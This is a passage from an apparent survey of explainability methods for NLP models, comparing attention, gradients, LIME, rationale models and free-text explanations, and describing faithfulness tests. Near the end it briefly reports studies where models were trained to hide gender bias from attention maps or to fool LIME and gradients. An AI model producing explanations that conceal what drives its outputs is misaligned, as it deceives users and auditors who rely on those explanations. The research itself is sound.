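In the learn-to-faithfully-explain paradigm, developers train the predictive model to suit an explanation method. In one version, an algorithm removes unnecessary words from a review, and the classifier learns to predict from the remaining words, which serve as the explanation. In earlier versions, a second model chose the words and was trained jointly with the classifier, so the choice of words could come to encode the label. For example, the second model might keep "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Training the two separately prevents this, but the explanations may still be unfaithful for inputs unlike the training data. Developers also need a mathematical objective that captures faithfulness well enough to optimise.

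The faithfulness measurable model paradigm instead makes explanations easy to test. Developers also train the model on texts with words removed, so that the incomplete sentences in an erasure test resemble its training data. Madsen and colleagues report that this worked with RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, without changing its architecture. An algorithm can then search for the explanation that scores best on the test.

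That search can take a lot of computation. The eight tokens of the comedy sentence allow 256 selections, and a review of 100 tokens allows more than 10³⁰. The training must also leave the model's accuracy intact. Because the search optimises the erasure score directly, a high score means the search worked, but it is not independent evidence that erasure measures faithfulness.

In the self-explaining model paradigm, a model writes its prediction and an explanation of it. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "self-explaining", which also covers attention and decision trees. The main examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model could in principle draw on everything that led to its prediction, since the same weights produce both texts. But developers train these explanations on examples written by people who cannot see how the model works. As of 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no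 way to make such explanations faithful and considered the approach dangerous without solid evidence.

The first two proposals show a weakness in the usual timing axis. An algorithm can search for an explanation after a model trained on incomplete texts has made its prediction. This method is post-hoc by the IBM survey's definition, but Madsen and colleagues do not call such methods post-hoc because the developer had to prepare the model for them during training. The axis combines two questions that can have different answers: when the explanation is computed, and whether training made the model suitable for explanation.

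They do not expect the old paradigms to disappear. They suggest that post-hoc explanations may suit cases where people can verify the result by other means, as in drug discovery, where an explanation supplies a hypothesis for an experiment. They also approve of companies choosing a model for its intrinsic interpretability, provided the companies measure how faithful its explanations are.

### Rudin's reason for keeping the distinction

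The contrast between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations has a purpose that does not depend on exactly when an explanation is produced. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing ideas of interpretability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the contrast to argue that developers should use interpretable models when decisions can seriously affect people's lives, as in criminal justice and medicine.

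Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong in some places, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the black box unnecessary. If the surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a judge cannot tell whether a particular defendant's explanation is one of them.

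Even a surrogate that agrees closely with the original model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may use race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history. She doesn't claim to know that COMPAS is fair, but argues that a surrogate cannot establish whether it depends on race, whereas people could inspect and debate an interpretable model.

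Heat maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a classifier used, but not why it chose one label over another. Rudin gives an example in which the heat map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". She criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies most directly to surrogates of a whole model. A gradient is not meant to reproduce the classifier, so it can be incomplete without being false. This difference roughly matches Søgaard's division between fitted and read-off explanations, but Rudin concludes that neither kind is adequate for high-stakes decisions. She also suggests calling surrogate explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which would at least stop users from mistaking them for the model's reasons.

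Rudin disputes that following the recommendation to use interpretable models would usually mean a large loss of accuracy. Three if-then rules that use only age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If each of 130 factors had an independent 1% chance of being entered incorrectly, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

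This evidence comes mainly from structured data, where each column has a clear meaning. For computer vision, Rudin claims only that designers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Free text is harder to reduce to a few meaningful columns, so the rearrest results do not show that a short list of rules could replace a neural text classifier. Madsen and colleagues accept that the trade-off is not inevitable, but add that companies often lack the expertise to build custom interpretable models. The simple models available to them, such as decision trees, cannot compete with pre-trained language models.

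Rudin also treats the distinction as a matter of degree. She describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables interact to models with only a light constraint, such as a requirement that the output rise with one variable. Her argument can therefore allow for borderline cases like the last-epoch probe, because it depends on how well people can inspect the model that makes the decision.

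### Keeping the axis in wider taxonomies

Speith keeps the distinction for practical reasons. His review identifies four ways of building taxonomies: by how a method works, by what kind of result it produces, by conceptual axes such as scope, or by a mixture of these. His combined taxonomy keeps timing, which he calls "stage", and adds how a method works, its result and its output format. He also proposes a decision tree for choosing a method. One of its early questions, which has no equivalent in Søgaard's grid, would be whether a system already exists or somebody still has to design it. This roughly matches the distinction between post-hoc and ante-hoc methods.

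Speith suggests fidelity as a possible further axis, separate from timing, because even post-hoc methods differ in how closely they follow the model. He expects methods that use a model's internals to have higher fidelity than those that use only its outputs, which is an empirical claim. He also warns that people may need post-hoc methods to understand a very large decision tree, so a model's category at the design stage may not describe the finished model.

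Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed more than 50 surveys and divided the axis more finely. They distinguish four ways to make a system explainable:

- An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, is one that people can understand directly.
- A blended model combines interpretable and opaque parts. A logic tensor network, for example, applies readable logical constraints to the outputs of a neural network.
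- A self-explaining model produces an explanation as an additional output, such as a sentence that justifies an image label.
- A post-hoc method uses a helper model, such as LIME's linear surrogate, and leaves the trained model unchanged.

This division again separates directly interpretable models from self-explaining ones, which Danilevsky and colleagues had merged. It also handles some cases that are hard to classify under a two-way split, such as semantic bottleneck networks. To build one, developers insert a layer into a trained image classifier, in which each dimension stands for a recognisable concept. They then train the connections into that layer and the part of the network that follows it.

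Schwalbe and Finzel call this procedure post-hoc but list the resulting network among the self-explaining models. The two labels are compatible because "post-hoc" describes when the developers added the concepts, while "self-explaining" describes the finished network, whose predictions pass through those concepts.

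## Does timing or access tell how faithful word-importance scores are?

Danilevsky and colleagues classify attention as self-explaining, Madsen and colleagues as intrinsic, and Lyu and colleagues as post-hoc. A user who relied on timing to assess faithfulness would therefore judge attention differently depending on the survey.

The IBM survey lists gradients and LIME-style changes to the input under both local post-hoc and local self-explaining methods. It lists attention under global post-hoc and local self-explaining methods. The same technique appears in more than one category partly because Danilevsky and colleagues classified whole papers, and a paper that presents its model as self-explaining may still use gradients to produce a heat map.

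Model access separates the methods more clearly than timing does, since attention, gradients and LIME each require a different kind of access. Experiments are needed to determine whether timing or access is related to faithfulness.

### How each method computes its scores

In the older models that most of the attention experiments used, an encoder such as a recurrent network reads the text and produces a hidden state *h*, a list of numbers, for each word. The attention layer gives each state a score *s* and turns the scores into weights:

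α(*t*) = exp(*s*(*t*)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*j*)), where *s*(*t*) = vᵀ tanh(W₁*h*(*t*) + W₂Q)

Here *t* is the word's position, Q is a query (for example, the encoded question in question answering), and v, W₁ and W₂ are learned parameters. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The model multiplies each state by its weight, adds up the results and predicts from the sum. Reading the weights requires access to the attention layer but no computation beyond the prediction.

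A transformer computes separate attention weights in every layer and every attention head, so anyone who wants one number per word must choose among them or combine them. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) use the last layer and average the attention from a special classification token to each word. The weights exist before the prediction, but this choice comes afterwards, which may be one reason surveys disagree about the timing of attention.

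Gradient scores are derivatives of the predicted probability with respect to each word's embedding, and computing them takes one backward pass after the prediction. Lyu and colleagues describe two problems with them. One is that a gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributes. In a linear model, a feature with weight 0.1 and value 50 contributes 5 to the output, and one with weight 2 and value 1 contributes 2, but the gradient ranks the second feature higher. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this in the linear case.

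The other problem is saturation. Suppose a model's output rises one for one with a feature until the feature reaches 1, and then stays level. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient and the gradient times the input are both zero, even though the feature has raised the output by 1.

Integrated gradients address saturation by comparing the input with an uninformative baseline *b*, such as a sentence of padding tokens. The method takes *k* steps from the baseline to the input and averages the gradients along the way:

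IG(*x*) = (*x* − *b*) ⊙ (1/*k*) Σᵢ ∇*f*(*b* + (*i*/*k*)(*x* − *b*))

Here *f* is the model's output before it is converted to a probability, and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the correct contribution of 1. With enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. But multiplying by (*x* − *b*) has no direct relation to the model, which Madsen and colleagues mention as one possible reason the method sometimes fails faithfulness tests.

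LIME needs only output probabilities, but it runs the classifier on many variants of the text. In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe, it chooses the weights **w** of a linear model that minimise

Σᵢ π(*x*ᵢ) · (*p*(*c* | *x*ᵢ) − **w**·**z**ᵢ)² + λ‖**w**‖₁

Here *p*(*c* | *x*ᵢ) is the probability of the predicted class *c* for the variant *x*ᵢ, the list **z**ᵢ records which words that variant keeps, and π gives more weight to variants closer to the original. For the comedy sentence, a variant that masks only "best" counts more than one that masks six of the eight tokens. The λ term pushes small weights to zero. Madsen and colleagues give a version that fits a logistic regression and leaves out π, so two implementations of "LIME" can score the same words differently.

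| Method | What it needs | When it runs | Timing according to surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Attention layers | During the prediction | Self-explaining, intrinsic or post-hoc |
| Gradient scores | Gradients | One backward pass after the prediction | Post-hoc, or both |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline | Many backward passes after the prediction | Post-hoc |
| LIME | Output probabilities | Many further runs after the prediction | Post-hoc |

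In one test, LIME's developers applied it to models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, so the important features were known. LIME recovered 90% of them. But a linear surrogate cannot match a boundary that curves around the example, however many variants it is fitted to.

### Two measures based on deletion

A test that works for all of these methods treats a heat map as a selection of words and checks what happens without them. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two popular measures of this kind in 2020. If *r* is the set of highest-scoring words in text *x*, and *c* is the predicted class, then

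comprehensiveness = *p*(*c* | *x*) − *p*(*c* | *x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*c* | *x*) − *p*(*c* | *r* alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the selected words. Low sufficiency means those words alone were nearly enough to produce it. The table applies both measures to two heat maps of the comedy sentence, using invented probabilities.

| Selected words | Whole sentence | Without them | Only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
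|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best", "unpredictable" | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| "year", "comedy" | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Both measures give the first map a better score, but they can conflict. In the sentence "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", a map that selects only "bad" might score well on sufficiency, because the word alone is enough for a negative label. It would score badly on comprehensiveness, because "mediocre" remains after "bad" is deleted. The results also depend on how many words the researcher selects. Some studies avoid that choice by deleting words in order of importance until the predicted label changes, and reporting the number of deletions.

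Deleting words can distort both measures because it leaves unnatural text. Without "best" and "unpredictable", the comedy sentence reads "the year's and most comedy", so the drop from 0.91 to 0.40 could be partly due to the broken grammar. The problem is worse for text than for images, because removing one pixel hardly changes what a picture shows.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues tested how much this matters for image classifiers. They removed the features that an explanation method ranked highest, in both the training and test data, then retrained the model and measured its accuracy again. The classifiers still achieved decent accuracy after losing 90% of their input features. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the large drops in earlier tests without retraining may have come from the unfamiliar inputs.

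In 2022, Yin and colleagues tried to avoid both unnatural text and retraining by slightly changing a word's embedding instead of deleting the word. A change of fixed size should affect the prediction more if the word is important. Lyu and colleagues point out that one word may have 100 neighbours within that distance and another only 10, so the change is more likely to produce an unfamiliar embedding for the second word.

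### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of word importance and whether different weights lead to different predictions, as they expected if the weights were faithful. They trained recurrent networks with attention on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

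They compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out scores, which record how the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. For comparison, they also trained networks with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately before the attention layer combines them. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the different predicted classes.

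| Dataset | Recurrent network: attention and gradients | Recurrent network: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
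| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

In recurrent networks, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out, which agreed better with each other. Low agreement does not show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is enough to explain a network. They also calculated gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which misses any effect a word has by changing those weights. Leave-one-out avoids this problem and gave comparable results.

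The simpler and recurrent networks compute attention at the same point and expose it in the same way, so timing and access don't explain the difference in their results. Attention agreed with gradients much more in the simpler networks, where words do not exchange information before attention is computed. These networks were about as accurate as the recurrent ones on classification but markedly worse at question answering, so the value of 0.84 describes a weaker model.

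To test the other expectation, Jain and Wallace replaced a trained network's attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the network gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They found very different weights that highlighted "was" and produced the same 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. They report that such alternatives very often existed for recurrent networks, and conclude that an attention heat map should not count as the reason for a prediction.

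This experiment shows that the output often does not depend on one particular set of attention weights, but not that the network ignored "waste". A recurrent network may already have carried information about "waste" to the state at "was", so attention to either position could pass it on. A probability near 0.01 is also so close to zero that fairly large changes inside the network may hardly move it.

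Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a model that had learned to produce them. Lyu and colleagues report that when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models specifically to reach such weights, the models seldom did. This weakens the claim that the original weights were arbitrary, since training apparently favours some weights over others. It doesn't establish that the learned weights identify the words that led to a prediction, and a second set of weights could also mean that a prediction has more than one valid explanation.

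A year later, Pruthi and colleagues did train models to produce misleading weights. Their models predicted a person's occupation from a text while giving very little attention to words such as "he" and "she". The predictions still depended on gender, but a user looking at the attention weights would have seen no sign of it. The experiment shows that attention can hide a bias if a developer trains the model for that purpose, but not how often ordinary training has this effect.

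In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank, by importance, the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those states represent. They tested classifiers for Yahoo questions and for IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Some classifiers applied attention to words and others to whole sentences. To erase a state, they set its attention weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, which kept the combined state from shrinking in a way it never did in training.

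Erasing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But even when the two weights were far apart, the effects on the output often differed little, and in most cases neither erasure changed the predicted label. Serrano and Smith suggest that this happened partly because the evidence was spread across the document. A question about sports, for example, might contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

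Serrano and Smith erased states inside the model, starting with the one that had the highest attention weight, until the predicted label changed. They compared this order with a random one and with an order based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. Attention often required fewer erasures than the random order. But in 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient order required fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Their test shows that better orders exist, though none of the orders they tried necessarily gives the smallest possible set of erasures. The gradients also rank states inside the model, so the experiment does not directly compare two heat maps over words.

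The results differ for tasks in which a model generates a new sequence. In machine translation, researchers found that modifying attention between the original sentence and the translation changes the output substantially, while modifying attention within either sentence has less effect. Lyu and colleagues report this work as an argument that critics generalised too far from classification.

Other researchers tried to make attention weights more faithful. Tutek and Šnajder trained models to keep each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. This reduced the mixing of information between words and made changes to the attention weights affect predictions more. Attention Rollout combines the weights from all layers instead of using those from one. But it did almost as badly as raw attention in a test of whether deleting words moved the prediction in the direction the scores indicated.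 Raw weights are at a disadvantage in that test because they are never negative, so they cannot mark a word as evidence against the prediction.

### Attention, gradients and surrogates under the same test

Chrysostomou and Aletras compared attention with gradient-based scores on BERT and two related transformers. They deleted words in order of importance and recorded the average fraction deleted before the predicted label changed. A lower fraction indicates more faithful scores.

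| Order of deletion | Film reviews | News topics | Medical evidence | Reading questions | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

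Attention needed fewer deletions than integrated gradients on all five datasets. The gap was 20 percentage points for news topics but only 2 for reading questions. Input times gradient was barely better than random on film reviews and slightly worse than random on tweets.

This appears to reverse the result of Serrano and Smith, in which gradients often did better than attention, but the experiments used different methods as well as different models. Serrano and Smith erased states at the attention layer, while Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text. The two studies also calculated gradients with respect to different things. Both found that attention usually beats a random order.

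Chrysostomou and Aletras then changed how they trained the transformers. They used TextRank, a method that scores words by their links to nearby words, and added a penalty when attention strayed from those scores:

training loss = classification error + λ · KL(attention, TextRank scores)

KL measures the difference between the two distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the label changed after significantly fewer deletions in 19 of 20 combinations of method and dataset. For attention on the reading questions, the figure fell from 0.40 to 0.19. The exception was attention on news topics, where it rose from 0.43 to 0.53.

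The best method also changed. On news topics, attention did best with ordinary training, but attention multiplied by its gradient did best with the penalty. On the reading questions, the opposite happened. The methods' timing and the access they need stayed the same, so neither can explain the new ranking. However, some of the general improvement may come from the models, since a model that changes its label more easily would need fewer deletions whatever order the words are deleted in. This is hard to rule out because the main comparison includes a random deletion order only for the ordinary models.

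Other comparisons also give mixed rankings. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that Atanasova and colleagues found in 2020 that gradient-based scores for transformers were generally more faithful than scores from surrogates such as LIME. This fits the idea that more access to the model makes scores more faithful. But the same study found explanations of transformers less faithful than explanations of simpler models, so faithfulness also depended on the model being explained. Also in 2020, Jain and colleagues found that attention generally outperformed gradients.

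Deletion tests create unnatural text, which could favour some methods. Two studies from 2022 tried to avoid this. Bastings and colleagues planted known clues in datasets and checked whether the heat maps found them. Madsen and colleagues adapted Hooker and colleagues' test to text by repeatedly masking the highest-scoring words and retraining the model. A 2024 paper by Madsen and colleagues reports that both studies found that faithfulness depends on the task and the model. Their agreement is some evidence for this, because planted clues and retraining have different weaknesses.

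Manipulation isn't limited to one timing or level of access either. Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention can hide a model's use of gender, and Wang and colleagues (2020) changed gradients greatly with little effect on the predictions. LIME needs only the outputs, but Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited a comparable weakness in it with a model that behaved well only on altered inputs.

Access decides which methods a user can run, and timing affects how much computation they need, but the experiments give less support for using either as a guide to faithfulness. When Jain and Wallace changed the encoder, attention's agreement with gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.4 to 0.69, although the timing of the explanation was the same. Scores that use gradients did not always stay clearly ahead of a random order, despite their access to the model's internals. Madsen and colleagues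 also cite theoretical work which suggests that no importance method will be best everywhere. A user therefore has more reason to trust a test on the model and task at hand than a ranking from another study.

### Attention in large language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers. To explain a generated answer, a user must recalculate the scores for each new token, and Madsen and colleagues caution that this may miss how the tokens depend on one another.

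*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the attention dispute to small language models, including GPT-2 and two Llama 3.2 models. The researchers shift attention between parts of the input, confirm that 16–24% of it has moved, and then test whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without that confirmation, an unchanged output could mean either that attention had no effect or that the intervention had not moved it.

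*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a language model is told not to produce a particular word. In the cases where the model was most likely to fail, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average of 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. If attention explained the outcome, one might expect the model to attend more to the forbidden word, or less to "Do not", when it fails. The figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but a heat map of them would not distinguish failure from success.

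This agrees with Chlenski and colleagues, who found that attention in open language models barely predicted the effect of removing a sentence. The doubts about attention first raised for recurrent classifiers in 2019 thus also apply to at least some current models. The newer results cover only attention, so they do not show whether its advantage over gradients in the BERT experiments holds in larger models.

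## Are self-explaining models one kind of thing?

Surveys use the label "self-explaining" for models that explain a prediction with attention weights, a selected rationale, a program or a written sentence. Danilevsky and colleagues group these models together because each explanation comes from information the model makes available while predicting. But the designs differ in whether the model has to use the explanation to make its prediction, and in what can influence the explanation.

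### Models that select a rationale

A rationale model has two parts. The selector *s* reads the whole text *x* and produces a mask *m*, which has a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it discards. The predictor *p* then classifies the text from the kept words alone:

*m* = *s*(*x*), *ŷ* = *p*(*m* ⊙ *x*)

A rationale model that applies the mask 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 to the eight tokens of "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" keeps "best and most unpredictable" and blanks out the rest. If a researcher replaces "comedy" with "thriller" but keeps the same mask, the predictor receives the same input and must return the same probability. Attention does not guarantee this, because a word with a low weight still contributes to the prediction. A rationale model does not guarantee it either if its predictor receives internal states for the kept words instead of the words themselves,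 since those states may carry information about neighbouring words.

The design also guarantees a rationale model a perfect score on sufficiency, one of the deletion measures. Sufficiency compares the prediction for the whole text with the prediction from the selected words, and the two are identical here because the predictor only ever sees the selected words. A perfect score is therefore no evidence about the quality of the model's rationales. The design does not guarantee a good score on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction changes when the selected words are deleted. In "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", the selector might keep "bad", but if someone deletes that word, it might keep "mediocre" and the prediction would stay negative.

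Discarded words can still influence the prediction through the selector. Putting the two steps together gives

*ŷ* = *p*(*s*(*x*) ⊙ *x*)

and the full text appears inside *s*. Suppose that replacing "comedy" with "thriller" leads the selector to keep only "most unpredictable", and that the probability of a positive label falls from 0.91 to 0.70. The word "comedy" then mattered to the prediction although it was never part of the rationale.

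In the worst case, the selector makes the decision and the predictor merely reads it off. Eight tokens allow 256 masks, and a classifier with two labels needs only two of them to pass on its answer. Madsen and colleagues' example of a selector that keeps "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones works this way. Joint training permits it because the usual objective rewards only accuracy and brevity:

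error(*y*, *ŷ*) + λ · (number of words kept)

A one-word code does very well on both terms. A user can therefore trust that the predictor saw only the rationale, but can't infer from this why the selector chose those words.

### Models that produce a program

Suppose a word problem asks what a family pays for four tickets at $12 each with a $10 voucher. A program-producing network *g* might write "subtract(multiply(12, 4), 10)", and an ordinary interpreter would return 38:

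π = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = execute(π)

This explanation gives a stronger guarantee than a rationale. The program π contains every step from the numbers to the answer, so a reader can check each one, and a different program would generally give a different answer. The guarantee does not cover *g*. The network may have output multiplication because it processed the word "each" correctly, or because most training problems with three numbers had this form.

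Danilevsky and colleagues call architectures that imitate human problem-solving steps partially interpretable. They leave open whether a model that shows its program but not how it arrived at that program is explainable in general, or only for some users. For example, a teacher can use the program to check the sum, but a developer can't use it to tell whether the model will handle differently worded problems.

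The steps may also be less transparent than their names suggest. In the neural module networks that Madsen and colleagues criticised, for example, a learned network carries out each step. A program of exact arithmetic operations does not have this problem, but both kinds of model count as self-explaining.

### Free-text explanations and the order of generation

A free-text explanation is harder to tie to a prediction because no interpreter executes it. What a user can learn from it depends partly on the order in which the system produces the explanation and the answer. In the table, an arrow means that one thing can influence another.

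| Design | Possible paths | Can the explanation affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | Input → answer; input and answer → explanation | No |
| Explain, then predict from the explanation alone | Input → explanation → answer | Yes, and nothing else reaches the predictor |
| Explain, then predict from the explanation and the input | Input → explanation → answer; input → answer | Yes, but the predictor may ignore it |
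| Joint generation | Input → shared internal state → explanation and answer | Only if the model generates the explanation first |

In joint generation, one network produces both the prediction and the explanation. The two may share a cause in the network's internal state, but they need not depend on the same parts of it.

Predicting from the explanation alone looks safest because it resembles a rationale model, with written sentences in place of selected words. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues built such a system for natural language inference and trained it on e-SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers explained why a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

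In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue that this system still resembles post-hoc explanation. To write an explanation of the correct label, the generator must first work out the label. The crowd workers' explanations also have a recognisable form for each label. A sentence such as "a couch is the same as a sofa" signals entailment, and "just because" followed by "does not mean" signals the neutral label (neither entailment nor contradiction). The predictor can therefore recover the label from the form and ignore the content. In later work, Camburu and colleagues found that a list of templates covers 97.4% of the explanations in the training set.

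Rationale models have the same weakness. All the information passes through the explanation, but the explanation may encode a decision the generator has already made for other reasons.

### NILE and the form of an explanation

Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, tries to remove this shortcut by using three language models, one for each label, to write an explanation supporting that label. In the simplest version, a classifier scores each explanation separately and chooses the label whose explanation scores highest. The user sees that explanation.

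NILE's generators also have to produce explanations for wrong labels. For a pair of sentences about a dog and a cat, the entailment generator might write "A dog is a cat". One version of NILE can use this false claim as evidence for contradiction. The explanation shown to the user is then only part of what led to the answer, because the rejected explanations also affected the scores.

Kumar and Talukdar compared NILE with two alternatives, using the same pre-trained models. The post-hoc baseline predicts from the sentence pair and then displays the explanation already written for the predicted label. Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 test examples.

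| System | What the predictor sees | Accuracy | Correct explanations out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc baseline | Sentence pair | 91.5% | 81.4 |
| Explain, then predict | One explanation | 86.2% | 71.2 |
| NILE, explanations only | Three explanations | 84.1% | 72.0 |
| NILE | Sentence pair and three explanations | 90.7% | 82.4 |

The annotators rated the post-hoc explanations almost as highly as NILE's, although the post-hoc predictions could not have depended on those explanations. Human ratings therefore don't show whether a design lets the explanation affect the answer. The only way to ensure that the predictor gets all its information from the explanations is to hide the sentence pair from it, which lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points.

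Giving NILE the sentence pair as input restores the accuracy but creates a new shortcut. When an explanation has the form typical of entailment, the classifier can judge from the pair itself whether entailment holds. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples with mismatched explanations. For an entailment pair, the classifier had to score the right explanation above entailment explanations written for other pairs.

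They then tested both versions by swapping each explanation for a random one of the same form. Without the extra training, accuracy on the development set fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the content of the explanations hardly mattered. With the extra training, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

An ordinary deletion test gave the opposite result. When the classifier saw only the explanations, the version without extra training reached 69.4% accuracy and the version with it only 46.1%. By the usual measure of sufficiency, the version that ignored the explanations' content was more faithful. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that such tests need to suit the task. However, their swap test closely resembles what they trained NILE to handle, and they acknowledge that NILE may have learned other shortcuts. The swap result shows that NILE's predictions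 depend on the content of the explanations, but the classifier may still use that content differently from how a person would.

### Why CAGE has two labels

The order affects how surveys classify CAGE, the system that might explain the comedy sentence with "unpredictable comedies are funny". Danilevsky and colleagues list the paper that introduced it, by Rajani and colleagues, as local and self-explaining, while Madsen and colleagues include CAGE among post-hoc methods.

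The two surveys emphasise different uses of the generator. Kumar and Talukdar describe the paper as an attempt to improve question answering. In their account, the generator writes an explanation from a question and its answer choices, and a predictor then uses the explanation to answer. This explain-then-predict design fits the self-explaining label. Madsen and colleagues describe a generator that receives the question with an answer and then explains that answer, which is post-hoc.

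Both descriptions are defensible, but Madsen and colleagues reported that the versions with and without the answer produced nearly the same explanations. The same sentence can therefore help cause one answer and only accompany another, and a reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell which.

### Does the order affect test results?

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests four arrangements built on the same pre-trained model, T5-base. Two train a single model to predict the label and write the explanation, and two use a separate model for each task. Within each pair, one arrangement conditions the explanation on a label and the other does not. The arrangement with separate models and label-conditioned explanations resembles NILE because one model writes an explanation for each possible label and another then selects the label.

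Their first test inserts words into the input until the prediction changes, then checks whether the new explanation mentions any of them. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labels the pair neutral, with the explanation that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the label to contradiction, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention the colour.

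The second test turns the explanation into a new input. For one pair of sentences, the model predicts neutral and generates the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers take "People are talking" as a new premise and "They are having a chat" as a new hypothesis. The model now predicts entailment, so the reasons in its explanation do not lead to its original answer.

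The table shows the percentage of all test examples for which each test detected an unfaithful explanation. CoS-E contains the common-sense questions from the CAGE paper, and the task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense.

| Arrangement | Inserted words: e-SNLI | Inserted words: CoS-E | Inserted words: ComVE | New input: e-SNLI | New input: ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
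| Joint, without a label | 34.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Separate, without a label | 35.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| Joint, with a label | 31.1 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Separate, with labels | 37.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 9.3 | 28.5 |

Camburu and colleagues expected separate models that explain first to be more faithful than joint ones. The joint models did slightly better in every comparison on the first test, but much worse on ComVE in the second. Atanasova and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the four arrangements.

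Every arrangement lets the predictor see the original input, so none forces the answer to depend on the explanation alone. This result therefore does not show that the causal path is irrelevant. The percentages rise when the search more often finds words that change the prediction, and the second test could construct new inputs for only 39–45% of e-SNLI examples, so they don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall.

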